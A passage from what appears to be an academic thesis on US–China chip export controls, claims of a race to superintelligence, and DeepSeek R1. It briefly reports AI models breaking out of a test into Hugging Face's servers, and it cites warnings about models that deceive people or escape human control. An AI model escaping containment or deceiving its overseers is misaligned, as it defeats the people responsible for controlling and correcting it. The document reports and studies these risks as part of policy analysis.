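Kot's explanation of the controls starts from the security dilemma and adds distinguishability, meaning how easily one state can tell another's military use of a technology from its civilian use. A government that can't tell them apart has more reason to fear any advance. Most writers on this subject look at the technology itself. For example, a missile is plainly a weapon, while an AI chip could be used for almost anything. Kot argues that distinguishability also depends on which country holds the technology.

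Two features of a country matter in this account. The first is how far private companies must serve the state, since a company that cannot refuse the government cannot credibly promise to keep its chips away from the army. The second is how closely civilian and military industry work together, since a civilian breakthrough is more likely to reach the armed forces where the two share laboratories and suppliers. Kot traces both in China from Mao's planned economy to Xi Jinping's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military research, and compares them with American export policy since the 1990s. For much of that time, Washington approved sales to civilian users and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. Kot argues that officials abandoned this approach as China's civilian and military users became harder to tell apart, and restricted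 sales to the whole country instead.

The text of the 2022 rule supports this. The Bureau wrote that earlier controls applied mainly when an American knew that a product would serve a forbidden purpose, and that military-civil fusion made this harder to know. It therefore required licences even where the seller could not determine the use. On the same day, it announced that foreign companies could be added to its Entity List, which covers organisations that need special licences, if their government kept American inspectors away for too long. It also added 31 organisations to a lesser list of companies it could not verify and removed nine that had satisfied it. Inspectors could evidently still distinguish between some buyers when they were allowed in.

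Sullivan makes a stronger claim than the Bureau in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that there is "no meaningful separation" between China's military and civilian realms. Inspections and better records might reassure Americans if the problem were only that they cannot tell which Chinese laboratories work for the army, but not if every laboratory does.

Kot places the argument within defensive realism, the branch of realism that stresses fear over ambition, but much of it would also fit constructivism. Israel's army and technology companies also share people and inventions, yet Washington does not treat every Israeli start-up as a danger. Close civil-military ties seem to alarm Americans mainly in countries they already distrust. Beijing can make the same complaint about the United States, since several American AI companies have Pentagon contracts and Chinese analysts cannot easily tell which of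 their models will help plan a war.

Kot warns that findings from a single case may not hold for other countries, and considers whether distinguishability might be a spurious cause. Officials who already feared China for other reasons might both notice its companies' military links and restrict trade, without the links causing the restrictions. Events since Kot finished the thesis in May 2025 add to that doubt, because Washington loosened some of its chip controls within months even though Chinese companies had become no more independent of the state or the army.

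### Acts and answers

The sequence below leaves out tariffs and many smaller listings of companies.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | — | Creates a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) |
| 2015 | Restricts sales to four supercomputing institutions | Issues Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to replace imports |
| 2018 | Bars the telecoms company ZTE from American parts, then relents | Steps up calls for self-reliance |
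| 2019–2020 | Restricts sales to Huawei, later including foreign-made chips | Creates a second chip fund of about 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) |
| October–December 2022 | Imposes the controls on advanced chips and equipment in October | Complains to the World Trade Organization in December |
| 2023 | Tightens the chip thresholds and covers more countries | Restricts use of chips from the American company Micron; requires licences to export gallium, germanium and graphite |
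| 2024 | Adds controls on memory chips and equipment in December | Creates a third fund of 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in May; bans gallium, germanium and antimony sales to America the day after the December controls |
| April–September 2025 | Blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows it | Requires licences to export seven rare earths; tells companies not to buy the H20 |
| September–October 2025 | Extends restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Announces sweeping controls on rare earths |
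| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |
| January 2026 | Lets companies apply to sell H200-class chips | Continues to favour domestic chips |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips in third countries | Threatens countermeasures |

The first three rows support the realist view. Made in China 2025, which called for China to supply 70 percent of its own core components and materials by 2025, came more than seven years before the October controls. But American restrictions also go back further than most accounts of the chip war suggest. In February 2015 Washington put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List because it believed their supercomputers helped develop nuclear weapons. The next year China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese processors. Chinese engineers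 had been developing that line of processors for about a decade, so it is hard to call the machine a response to the American restriction.

ZTE is the better case for constructivism. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it for seven years because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped most of its business within weeks. President Trump then agreed to lift the ban, and ZTE paid a $1 billion fine. Chinese officials had complained about foreign chips for years, but now they had seen the US government bring a large company close to collapse with a single order, then save it by reversing the decision.

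Washington next restricted Huawei's purchases of American technology, in 2019. In 2020 it extended the rule to chips made abroad with American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips. Huawei is now the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. The pressure surely sped up its chip development, though it had run its own chip design company since 2004.

After October 2022, responses became faster and more frequent. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau changed the limits to cover those chips, while exempting some chips for consumer products, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains. Three days after that rule came out, China announced that graphite exports would require licences. China's chip funds could be explained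 by its fear of losing suppliers, but its controls on minerals such as graphite and gallium were meant to make other countries fear losing theirs.

Where the story begins still affects which side appears to have started each round. Phenomenal World presents the October 2025 rare earth controls as an unexpected move by Beijing while Washington was relaxing its stance. Ten days earlier, however, the Bureau had extended its restrictions to companies owned by Chinese firms already on its restricted list, which affected thousands of businesses. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended that extension until 9 November 2026.

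### Did the controls teach Beijing to fear dependence?

The chip funds allow a rough comparison of Chinese public investment before and after the controls. The funds came roughly five years apart. The second was about 47 percent larger than the first, and the third, which came after the controls, was about 69 percent larger than the second. Growth sped up, but it was already fast, and three funds are too few to establish a trend. The comparison also leaves out investment by local governments and private investors.

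Official Chinese figures for the whole industry changed in the same direction. Chinese factories made about 359 billion chips in 2021 and 451 billion in 2024, while spending on imported chips fell from about $433 billion to $386 billion. Most of the chips made in China were simple ones that the controls hardly affected.

The change in AI chips was much larger. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He wanted to sell there again, so he had reason to choose a high number. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40 percent in 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, and forecast 8 percent for 2026. But the research firm IDC found that Nvidia had 34 percent and Huawei 28 percent in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's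 China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

Bernstein's forecast of an 8 percent share for Nvidia now looks too low. Even if Nvidia sold nothing after June, its share for the year would fall that far only if the market were more than three times as large in the second half as in the first. The two firms may also be counting different things, but Nvidia's share is clearly falling. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips now make up more than half of the home market, although Nvidia's are still ahead for training the most advanced models.

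A constructivist can accept that Beijing wanted self-reliance in 2014 and still cite the 95 percent figure as evidence that the controls changed buyers' behaviour. For eight years, Chinese AI companies kept buying American chips despite the government's calls for Chinese ones, because the American chips were better and nobody expected to lose access to them. Engineers and managers then learned that they could suddenly lose a supplier, and officials who had warned about dependence found it easier to get a hearing.

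A realist can explain the buyers' behavior more simply. Washington stopped them from buying Nvidia's best chips, so they bought more Chinese ones, as they would have done whatever they thought of the United States. A realist would also expect any large state to want a safe supply of something this important. Sullivan's speech is good evidence for that. He praised the CHIPS Act, in which Congress had just committed $52 billion to chipmaking, partly to reduce American reliance on foreign-made chips. Most of those chips came from Taiwan and South Korea, which were friendly and had never threatened to cut America off. If the United States hedges against friends, China was unlikely to do less against a country it regarded as an opponent.

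A constructivist might fairly object to the comparison, since Washington feared a Chinese attack on Taiwan and not Taiwan itself. But a buyer who may lose a supplier wants another one whatever the cause. The American example shows that a state can want its own chips even when its supplier isn't hostile, though not how much such a state would spend or how much inconvenience it would accept.

### What the reversals show

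The two readings differ most over what should happen when American chips come back on sale. If Chinese companies had only been short of supply, they should have bought the chips. In July 2025, after lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20, which it had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark recalled the opium trade and so angered Chinese officials that they told companies not to buy the chip. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. The ban must have had gaps, given IDC's figures for 2026.

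China's refusal of the H20 after Lutnick's remark is the episode's best evidence for constructivism. The chip was no worse after he spoke, and ABC News reports that Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so China gave up chips it could have used. But Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei, and the remark gave it a good excuse. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the government has pressed AI companies directly to use local chips, and that people in the industry say the switch had been building for years. A cautious buyer might also refuse the H20 without any anger, after seeing Washington ban it and then allow it within three months.

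Washington went further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for licences to export the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show that American customers would not have to wait, keep shipments to China below half of those to American customers, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. These conditions partly restore the old attempt to separate acceptable users from dangerous ones, which Kot thought Washington had found untenable. They also bring back something like the sliding scale, since Nvidia already had a newer generation of chips for its American customers.

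In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and the weights of some advanced models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* summarises. The Trump administration declined to enforce it that May. Chinese-owned firms outside China still need licences, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed after companies asked. That requirement dates from November 2023, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains.

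The newest rule, issued on 16 November 2026, concerns chips that Chinese companies rent rather than buy. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their users, and sellers need further licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Trump left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet Xi, and said relations with China were very good. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) also reports Trump's suggestion that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

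These changes are hard to explain if the rivalry dictates chip policy. The United States and China were strong competitors throughout, and each government still saw the other as one. The Bureau cited American technological superiority as its reason for selling the H200, the same reason Sullivan had given for withholding chips. The change was mostly in opinion about means, namely whether China would be weaker without American chips or when dependent on them. Neither Waltz's theory nor Wendt's explains such a change, though both are compatible with it.

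Realists can explain some of the timing. In 2025 China showed that it could stop American factories by withholding rare earths, and Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. Realists count the ability to hurt a rival as power, even if it produces no new chips. This explains the truce of November 2025 better than the rule of November 2026, which Washington issued while China still had its minerals.

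### What the tests can settle

China's policy of self-reliance came well before October 2022, so the controls cannot have created it, which rules out the strongest version of the self-fulfilling prophecy. The controls may still have made the policy more urgent, and earlier US measures against ZTE and Huawei may have done the same. American policy also changed while capabilities did not, most obviously when Washington blocked and then allowed the same chip within three months. This counts against a simple version of either theory.

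The hostility is mutual, and in several rounds each government responded to a specific act within days, but it looks more like rivalry than enmity. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that when China's Foreign Ministry condemned the newest rule as "economic coercion", its spokesman also complained that the rule broke understandings between the two governments. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but asked for a return to consultation. Diplomats say such things out of habit, but both governments have also suspended controls in return for concessions, which would make little sense if each expected the other to destroy it.

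It is much harder to know whether the hostility would continue after it stopped being useful. China has turned away chips that its companies could use, and American companies have lost much of a large market, but each government can justify these losses as necessary for security. Companies and outside critics have often warned publicly that the chip controls do more harm than good. What officials heard from their own advisers would be better evidence, but little of it is public.

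The evidence also does not show how far China would have moved toward self-reliance without the controls. Beijing would almost certainly have kept subsidising chips. But Chinese AI companies might have kept buying Nvidia's, as they had through eight years of official encouragement to do otherwise. Huawei would then have had far fewer customers to pay for its next design.

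## The claim that China is racing to superintelligence

Officials defended the chip controls mainly by pointing to weapons, surveillance and the value of a large lead. Some Americans go further and say that China is trying to be the first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and would use it to dominate everyone else. If this was already true when they began to say it, their warnings cannot be a self-fulfilling prophecy. It therefore matters what China was doing then, as well as what it is doing now.

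### Where the claim comes from

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied with an article accusing China hawks of manufacturing an arms race.

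The comparison with the Manhattan Project is awkward. The United States began that project largely because scientists feared a German atomic bomb, and continued it after Allied intelligence learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 had already supplied much of the reasoning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as arguing that a lead of only months could be decisive once AI began to improve itself. He wanted the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the technology's benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on it. Yet even he wrote of China's mobilisation as a future possibility, saying that it would be a formidable competitor "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI".

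Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in October 2024 that democracies form an alliance, or "entente", to develop powerful AI quickly, keep the best chips from their adversaries, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand. Americans remember 1991 as the end of the cold war, but it was also the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet state broke up. A Chinese official could easily read the phrase as a plan to end his own government. Amodei presented the alliance as a defence against autocracies that might conquer or sabotage democracies, so each side could see itself as the one under threat.

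Later versions differ about what the danger is. Beall (2025) told a congressional committee that "a race toward artificial superintelligence" was under way, but described it as humanity's race against time and its own creation. He feared superintelligence in any country, but most of all in a hostile one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that America's economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage. Yet much of what Axios then described was commercial, with Chinese companies flooding the world with cheap drones, batteries and driverless cars. That would seriously hurt American industry but fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

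### Why a realist might race whatever China intends

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing use two arguments that are easy to confuse. Some think a decisive advantage is worth pursuing even if the attempt provokes China to do the same. More of them say that China would race anyway, so the United States gives up nothing by racing too. The first argument, if sound, doesn't need evidence about China, but the second does. Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* having often heard the second argument from people who admitted that they were not China experts. Graylin called it "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

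The argument begins with the use of AI to do AI research. Suppose an American laboratory is seven months ahead when its models become good enough to speed up its research tenfold. By the time a Chinese laboratory reaches the same point, the American one has made seventy months of progress at the old pace. The lead is still seven months on the calendar, but the gap between their systems is now equivalent to nearly six years of ordinary progress. Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger version in which the leader's pace keeps rising and nobody can ever catch up.

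A lead in research would then have to become a military lead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck another's infrastructure or defeat its army but would still have to fear its nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also find or block those weapons, and so could decide its rivals' fate. The paper compares a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors among the Aztecs.

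Even if Chinese leaders sincerely want AI only for factories and hospitals, Copeland's worry that they might change their minds still applies. American leaders could not wait for evidence of hostility, because by the time they had it they might be unable to respond. Mearsheimer's theory, offensive realism, supports the same conclusion. It holds that great powers seek as much power as they can get because the strongest state is the safest, but that oceans have so far kept any of them from ruling the whole world. Maurizio Tinnirello applied this theory to AI and global hegemony in 2019. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, cites him on the possibility that the winner would replace anarchy with hierarchy. The argument that anarchy is what states make of it would then no longer apply.

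This is the strongest form of the realist case, and Wendt's advice to act on probabilities does not refute it, because a government may sensibly give up a lot to avoid even a small chance of permanent subjection. But the same reasoning counts against racing if haste creates a small chance of an equally permanent harm. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose a race, that the race might start a war, and that both countries might lose control of what they build. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect dominance assume the winner can control its superintelligence. If that assumption is wrong, the winner may gain nothing. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home.

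Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw a different conclusion from realist premises. If other states would find a monopoly intolerable, they will try to prevent it. They could sabotage the project by corrupting its training with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", on the model of nuclear deterrence, and argues that it already exists between the leading AI powers. It notes that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

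So two groups of Americans both assume anarchy and a decisive advantage from superintelligence, but one recommends racing to build it and the other expects such an attempt to fail. If sabotage can stop a race, there is less to gain from racing, and each government's beliefs about the other matter again. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over something that looked harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Leaders would have to judge how far along the other side was, with poor information and little time.

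### Fearon's doubts

Aschenbrenner thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. James Fearon disputes this in his chapter of a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state devastate its enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States, but the United States cannot safely invade it and has not managed to coerce it into giving up its weapons. An AI that made America or China many times richer would not change this unless it also let that country destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving.

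The first of these is hard. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one independently, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent each, the chance rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves roughly a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker also couldn't test such an attack beforehand. Fearon thinks a leader could have little confidence in an AI's estimate of success, since the estimate would depend on thousands of steps that nobody had ever tried together.

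A cyberattack might avoid the need to destroy every launcher by disabling the command system they share. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and that an outage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. A perfect defence would have to stop missiles that can change course unpredictably, and a frightened state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack Russian airfields.

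Fearon concedes that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent values less than survival. Better targeting, for example, might help an attack on Taiwan. He also concedes that a country might gain a large conventional advantage for a time if it alone could find and close every hole in its own networks while disabling its opponent's. He says he has no considered view on AI systems acting on their own, and he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, except that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems.

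Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as biological weapons were before modern medicine. This is a fair objection to treating Fearon's argument as proof. But Fearon has a good reply to those who grant a future AI any power consistent with physics. If a machine really conferred godlike power, he says, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

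If Fearon is right, winning the race would bring a large but not decisive advantage, and American policy should depend partly on what China intends. But leaders may not believe him. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decision-makers expect of it. A government could start a preventive war because it fears a disarming strike that its enemy could never have carried out. Mueller gives beliefs about the technology much the same role that Wendt gives to beliefs about the other state, though Mueller is not writing as a constructivist.

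### What Chinese officials and companies want

Chinese interest in AGI is real, and some of it is older than the American claims of 2024.

| Date | Who | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body | Value the development of *tongyong* AI and guard against its risks |
| April 2023 | High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek | Set up a new organisation to pursue AGI |
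| July 2025 | The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan | Share infrastructure and safety work, and help developing countries through the United Nations |
| August 2025 | The State Council's AI+ Initiative | Bring agents and smart devices to over 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 |
| September 2025 | Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu | Build superintelligence |
| October 2025 | The Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan | Carry out AI+ in full and lead in industrial uses of AI |
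| 2026 | The AI company Zhipu | Make its next model fully self-training |

The Politburo's phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean AI with general uses. Later government documents suggest that officials care most about those uses. Under AI+, the State Council wants AI in science, factories, shops, public services and government offices, and measures success by how widely people adopt it. A country could meet all these targets with models a year behind the best American ones. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term interest in development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) places that interest within a much longer Chinese history of using science to develop the economy and build the state.

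The July 2025 Action Plan is weaker evidence. Beijing issued it three days after the American plan, with its talk of dominance, so the contrast was useful publicity. AI+ deserves more weight because it sets priorities for how Chinese officials spend their time and money.

Chinese companies set more ambitious goals than the government does in its documents. Alibaba's goal would alarm an American who took it literally. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), however, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Alibaba had set a grandiose goal while actually selling cloud services. An American company that announces superintelligence may also be selling something, but Americans do not usually conclude that it has no intention of building it. It would be fairer to say that both countries have companies with this ambition, and that only American officials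 have adopted much of their language.

Spending also provides some evidence against the claim. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was around $72 billion, about four times as much. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably try to close such a gap. But American controls limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies could buy, so the gap only partly reflects how much they wanted to spend. The dollar comparison also doesn't account for the lower prices Chinese builders pay for many things.

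The way Chinese companies release their models is better evidence. Zhou Li (周力) (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), counts Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 among the leading Chinese models, and anyone can download all three. A state seeking a lasting monopoly would not want its companies to give their best work to its enemies. A company that is behind has good reason to give its models away, because free models attract users and reduce the leaders' profits, though it might stop once it was ahead. For now, the practice fits a contest for customers much better than one for domination.

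Zhou Li does think there is a race, and describes an escalating competition in models. But he sees the prizes as industry, influence over rules and a place in the world market, and he regards electricity as a decisive constraint. He cites a forecast that data centres would use 26 percent more power in 2026 than in 2025. He also lists American measures, including the $500 billion Stargate computing project, as signs that Washington now treats AI as a tool of national security. His account treats the United States as a rival and assumes that both countries will survive the competition.

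### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out the case against the American claim most fully in *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*. The fiction, in his view, is that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to turn it into lasting dominance, not that the two countries compete at all. He thinks the fiction is dangerous because Americans who believe it may act in ways that make it true, which is almost exactly the mechanism Wendt describes.

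He also lists the assumptions that a permanent lead requires, including AI that speeds up AI research and an advantage that the leader can keep or increase indefinitely. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he allows that AI might at some point make such a lead possible. This weakens the case for the word "fiction". If a lasting advantage is plausible, a cautious American official may prepare for it without having been deceived about China. The argument against racing must then rest more on the danger of provoking China or of losing control than on the absence of a Chinese race.

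Rendall and colleagues take roughly this position in their October 2026 paper. They find that China is not obviously "talking or behaving", at least in public, as if it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. They argue that Washington should share what it learns about controlling AI, as it shared with the Soviet Union the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing would be in America's interest even if China gave nothing back. It would also signal that America did not want a race.

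The phrase "in public" matters because China could be running a secret project, and a government that wanted to surprise the world would have good reason to publish documents about smart appliances. Still, a project at the frontier needs huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of well-known researchers, which are hard to hide from foreign intelligence services. People who allege such a project should be able to point to some of these. The lack of public evidence doesn't settle the question, but the burden of proof remains with the people making the claim.

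### The signs of 2026

According to Thompson, several AI experts insisted for years that the Chinese government and laboratories were not "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the possibility of AGI seriously. That claim is harder to defend now. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) collects recent remarks by Chinese laboratory leaders about AI that improves itself. He reports Zhipu's plan for a self-training model and says that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

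In a *People's Daily* conversation, excerpted in China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses. He says superintelligence would resemble a living thing whose thoughts people could not follow, and he asks what would happen if it were malevolent. He wants safety to come first. A Chinese company can therefore say it is pursuing AGI and mean a very good tool, while an American reader takes it to mean the last step before superintelligence. But if AGI quickly leads to superintelligence by automating its own improvement, as Aschenbrenner expected, intending it only as a tool will not prevent the danger Zeng describes.

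In November 2026, Qing Yuan (青原) (2026) wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs adds that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

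The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after others on faked recordings of politicians and attacks on water and power systems. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, of stretching the idea of national security to cover AI and repeatedly imposing export controls. He says this has damaged trust and blocked cooperation on military AI. But he does not say that China must therefore reach superintelligence first, or call for anyone to slow down. He recommends starting with the subjects that divide governments least, such as disaster relief and public health, while keeping AI under human control. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website published the part of the essay containing the survival warning as a separate article, which did not include the complaint about export controls from a later part.

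Although an essay in a Party journal is not policy, the journal's editors are unlikely to have printed and then repeated such a sentence against the leadership's wishes. At the least, a Chinese official can now discuss the danger of superintelligence openly without seeming eccentric.

### Prophecy, progress or shared fear

If American talk of a race had produced this change, Chinese writers should be citing it as a reason to go faster. The best example so far is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expects AI to overtake him at his speciality within a year. He writes that if he slowed down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He also says he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and especially does not want Anthropic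 to control it.

Liu reasons as a realist would expect. He would rather that nobody raced, but he races because he cannot stop the others. His fear of Anthropic controlling the best AI also resembles the American fear of a Chinese monopoly. But he is mostly describing competition between companies, which would exist even if there were only one country, and his remedy is to give everyone cheap access to advanced AI. One engineer also cannot speak for a government, so his post is not evidence that Beijing has begun a race. It does show how the prophecy might come true in China, through people who keep working because they distrust the leading American companies.

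The timing suggests that AI itself did more to change minds. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Within days, Zhong Yan (钟言) (2026) responded on *Qiushi*'s website with *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). He explained how an AI could do great damage while pursuing a harmless goal, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI entirely. He blamed American policy for putting too little emphasis on safety, but did not conclude that China should build such models first or stop building them. Qing Yuan's sentence about models escaping constraints, published four months later, reads like a continuation of his argument.

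Chinese and American fears also come partly from the same people. Cowhig's *2026* (2026) translates a Global Times report from September about three Anthropic researchers who warned that AI might destroy humanity within the decade. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's most eminent computer scientist, Andrew Yao, on the "existential risks" of models that deceive people, and Zeng's warning to the UN Security Council about human extinction. Zeng and Xue Lan, another Chinese expert, later joined an event held by US Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng says in Pekingnology's transcript that he supports stopping superintelligence because nobody has a practical way to keep it safe.

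This looks something like Wendt's common fate, with scientists such as Yao and Zeng persuading others of it. But fear of superintelligence does not automatically lead to restraint. Aschenbrenner feared it too, and argued that the United States needed a healthy lead so that it could slow down at the critical moment. If a Chinese official concluded the same about China, the shared fear would help cause the race.

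### Is the race mutual?

The American claim most clearly fails the test of mutuality. Americans have publicly described a race to superintelligence and permanent dominance for more than two years, but no comparable statement by the Chinese government has been found. Chinese writers accuse Washington of seeking hegemony and abusing the concept of national security. They mostly respond by calling for open models, cooperation and a larger role for developing countries, all of which would help China compete. So far, Beijing has not adopted the role it would have in Wendt's cycle.

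The 2024 claims that China was racing to superintelligence also preceded any known national programme to reach it, and Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign of one in October 2026. Chinese companies, however, already had the ambition. High-Flyer announced its pursuit of AGI more than a year before Aschenbrenner's essay, so neither he nor the commission could have prompted that interest.

Chinese models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026 without the government openly adopting the goal that a simple realist argument predicts. A realist could reply that Chinese leaders did not yet believe in superintelligence and will behave as expected once they do. That may well be right, but it makes their conduct depend on their beliefs about the technology, which is close to Mueller's view. This reply also makes the realist argument testable. If Chinese leaders come to accept that superintelligence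 is near and still prefer joint limits to a race, then the prospect of a decisive advantage does not by itself determine what states will do.

It is harder to judge whether the American belief would survive once it stopped being useful, because nobody has yet offered Washington a clear deal in which both countries would show restraint on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner would negotiate only after it had become obvious that America was winning, so Chinese restraint before then would not change his policy. Someone who believes that China will race anyway can also treat every cautious Chinese statement as deception.

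Chinese restraint is also easier to observe while China is behind. The American claim would be much closer to the truth if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, or if Beijing gathered the country's leading researchers and chips into a closed national project.

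## DeepSeek and the distillation accusations: one set of facts, several readings

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through hard problems step by step before it answers, and let anyone download it. Within ten days people in Washington were citing R1 to support contradictory policies. Wendt holds that material facts have no inherent meaning, and R1 is a good test of that claim because DeepSeek published most of the facts and the Americans who disagreed about them were reading the same documents.

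### What DeepSeek released

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its reasoning model. The researchers started from V3, a general model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and gave it problems with known answers, many of them in mathematics or programming, without giving it examples of reasoning to copy. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The researchers then used worked examples and further training to make its answers readable, and released the result as R1.

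R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. It scored 79.8 percent on the same competition, against 79.2 for o1, and came close to it in programming contests. It was somewhat worse at graduate-level science questions and much worse at recalling obscure facts (30 percent against 47). The researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

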